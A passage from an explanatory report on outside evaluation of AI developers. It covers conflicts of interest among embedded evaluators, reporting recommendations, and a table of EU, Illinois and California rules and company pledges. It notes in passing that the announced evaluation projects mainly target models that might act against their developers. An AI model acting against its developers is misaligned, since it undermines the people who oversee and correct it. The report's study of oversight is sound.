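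It is hard to fund evaluators without creating a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits that bring their own funding avoid this conflict, but they are small, and a long assignment may occupy most of their staff.

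Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

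*Embedded Assessments* recommends continuous access for the evaluator and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether any removal affected the conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board.

The announced projects deal mainly with models that might act against their developers, and none covers teen modes, parental alerts or crisis messages. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims one by one and try to verify or falsify them, a method that could also work for these features. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could test the claim that parents hear about a crisis within an hour, and could include cases where an alert should have gone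 out but didn't.

### Rules and promises by December 2026

The table lists the main rules and promises that could bring outside testing closer to release. The two Californian bills have by now either become law or failed, because the state's legislative session ended in August 2026 and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed a month later. It is worth checking the outcome before relying on those rows.

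| Rule or promise | Status | Who evaluates | When | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In force for developers that sign it | Qualified outside evaluators, as well as the developer | Mainly before release, with 20 business days as guidance | Outputs: dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| EU Digital Services Act, data access for researchers | In force; covers non-public data since October 2025 | Researchers whom a national regulator has approved | After release | Potentially outcomes |
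| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026; audits from 2028 | A third party that the developer hires | Every year | Compliance |
| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025; final outcome unconfirmed | Private bodies with state approval | When a developer seeks certification | Compliance with the body's standards |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025; final outcome unconfirmed | Auditors who enrol with the state | Whenever an audit takes place | Sets rules for auditors and orders no audits itself |
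| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators | Voluntary; access under way by October 2026 | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators | During development and use | Model risks and internal safety practices |
| OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators | Voluntary; first agreements in November 2026 | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | During development, in pilots | Outputs, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests |
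| White House accord | Voluntary; September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | As each company arranges | Safety controls |

Only the EU's data rules clearly provide for outcome evaluations. They let approved researchers request data to study the effects of a platform's measures against serious risks, and a teen mode could count as such a measure. But the rules cover only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot inside a large social network might be covered as part of the network, but a separate chatbot app would need its own designation. Researchers must also get each request approved, so the data may arrive long after launch.

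Illinois law will require regular audits, but they will check whether a developer has complied with the act. The act requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor could confirm that a company has published and followed its framework without opening a test account as a teenager.
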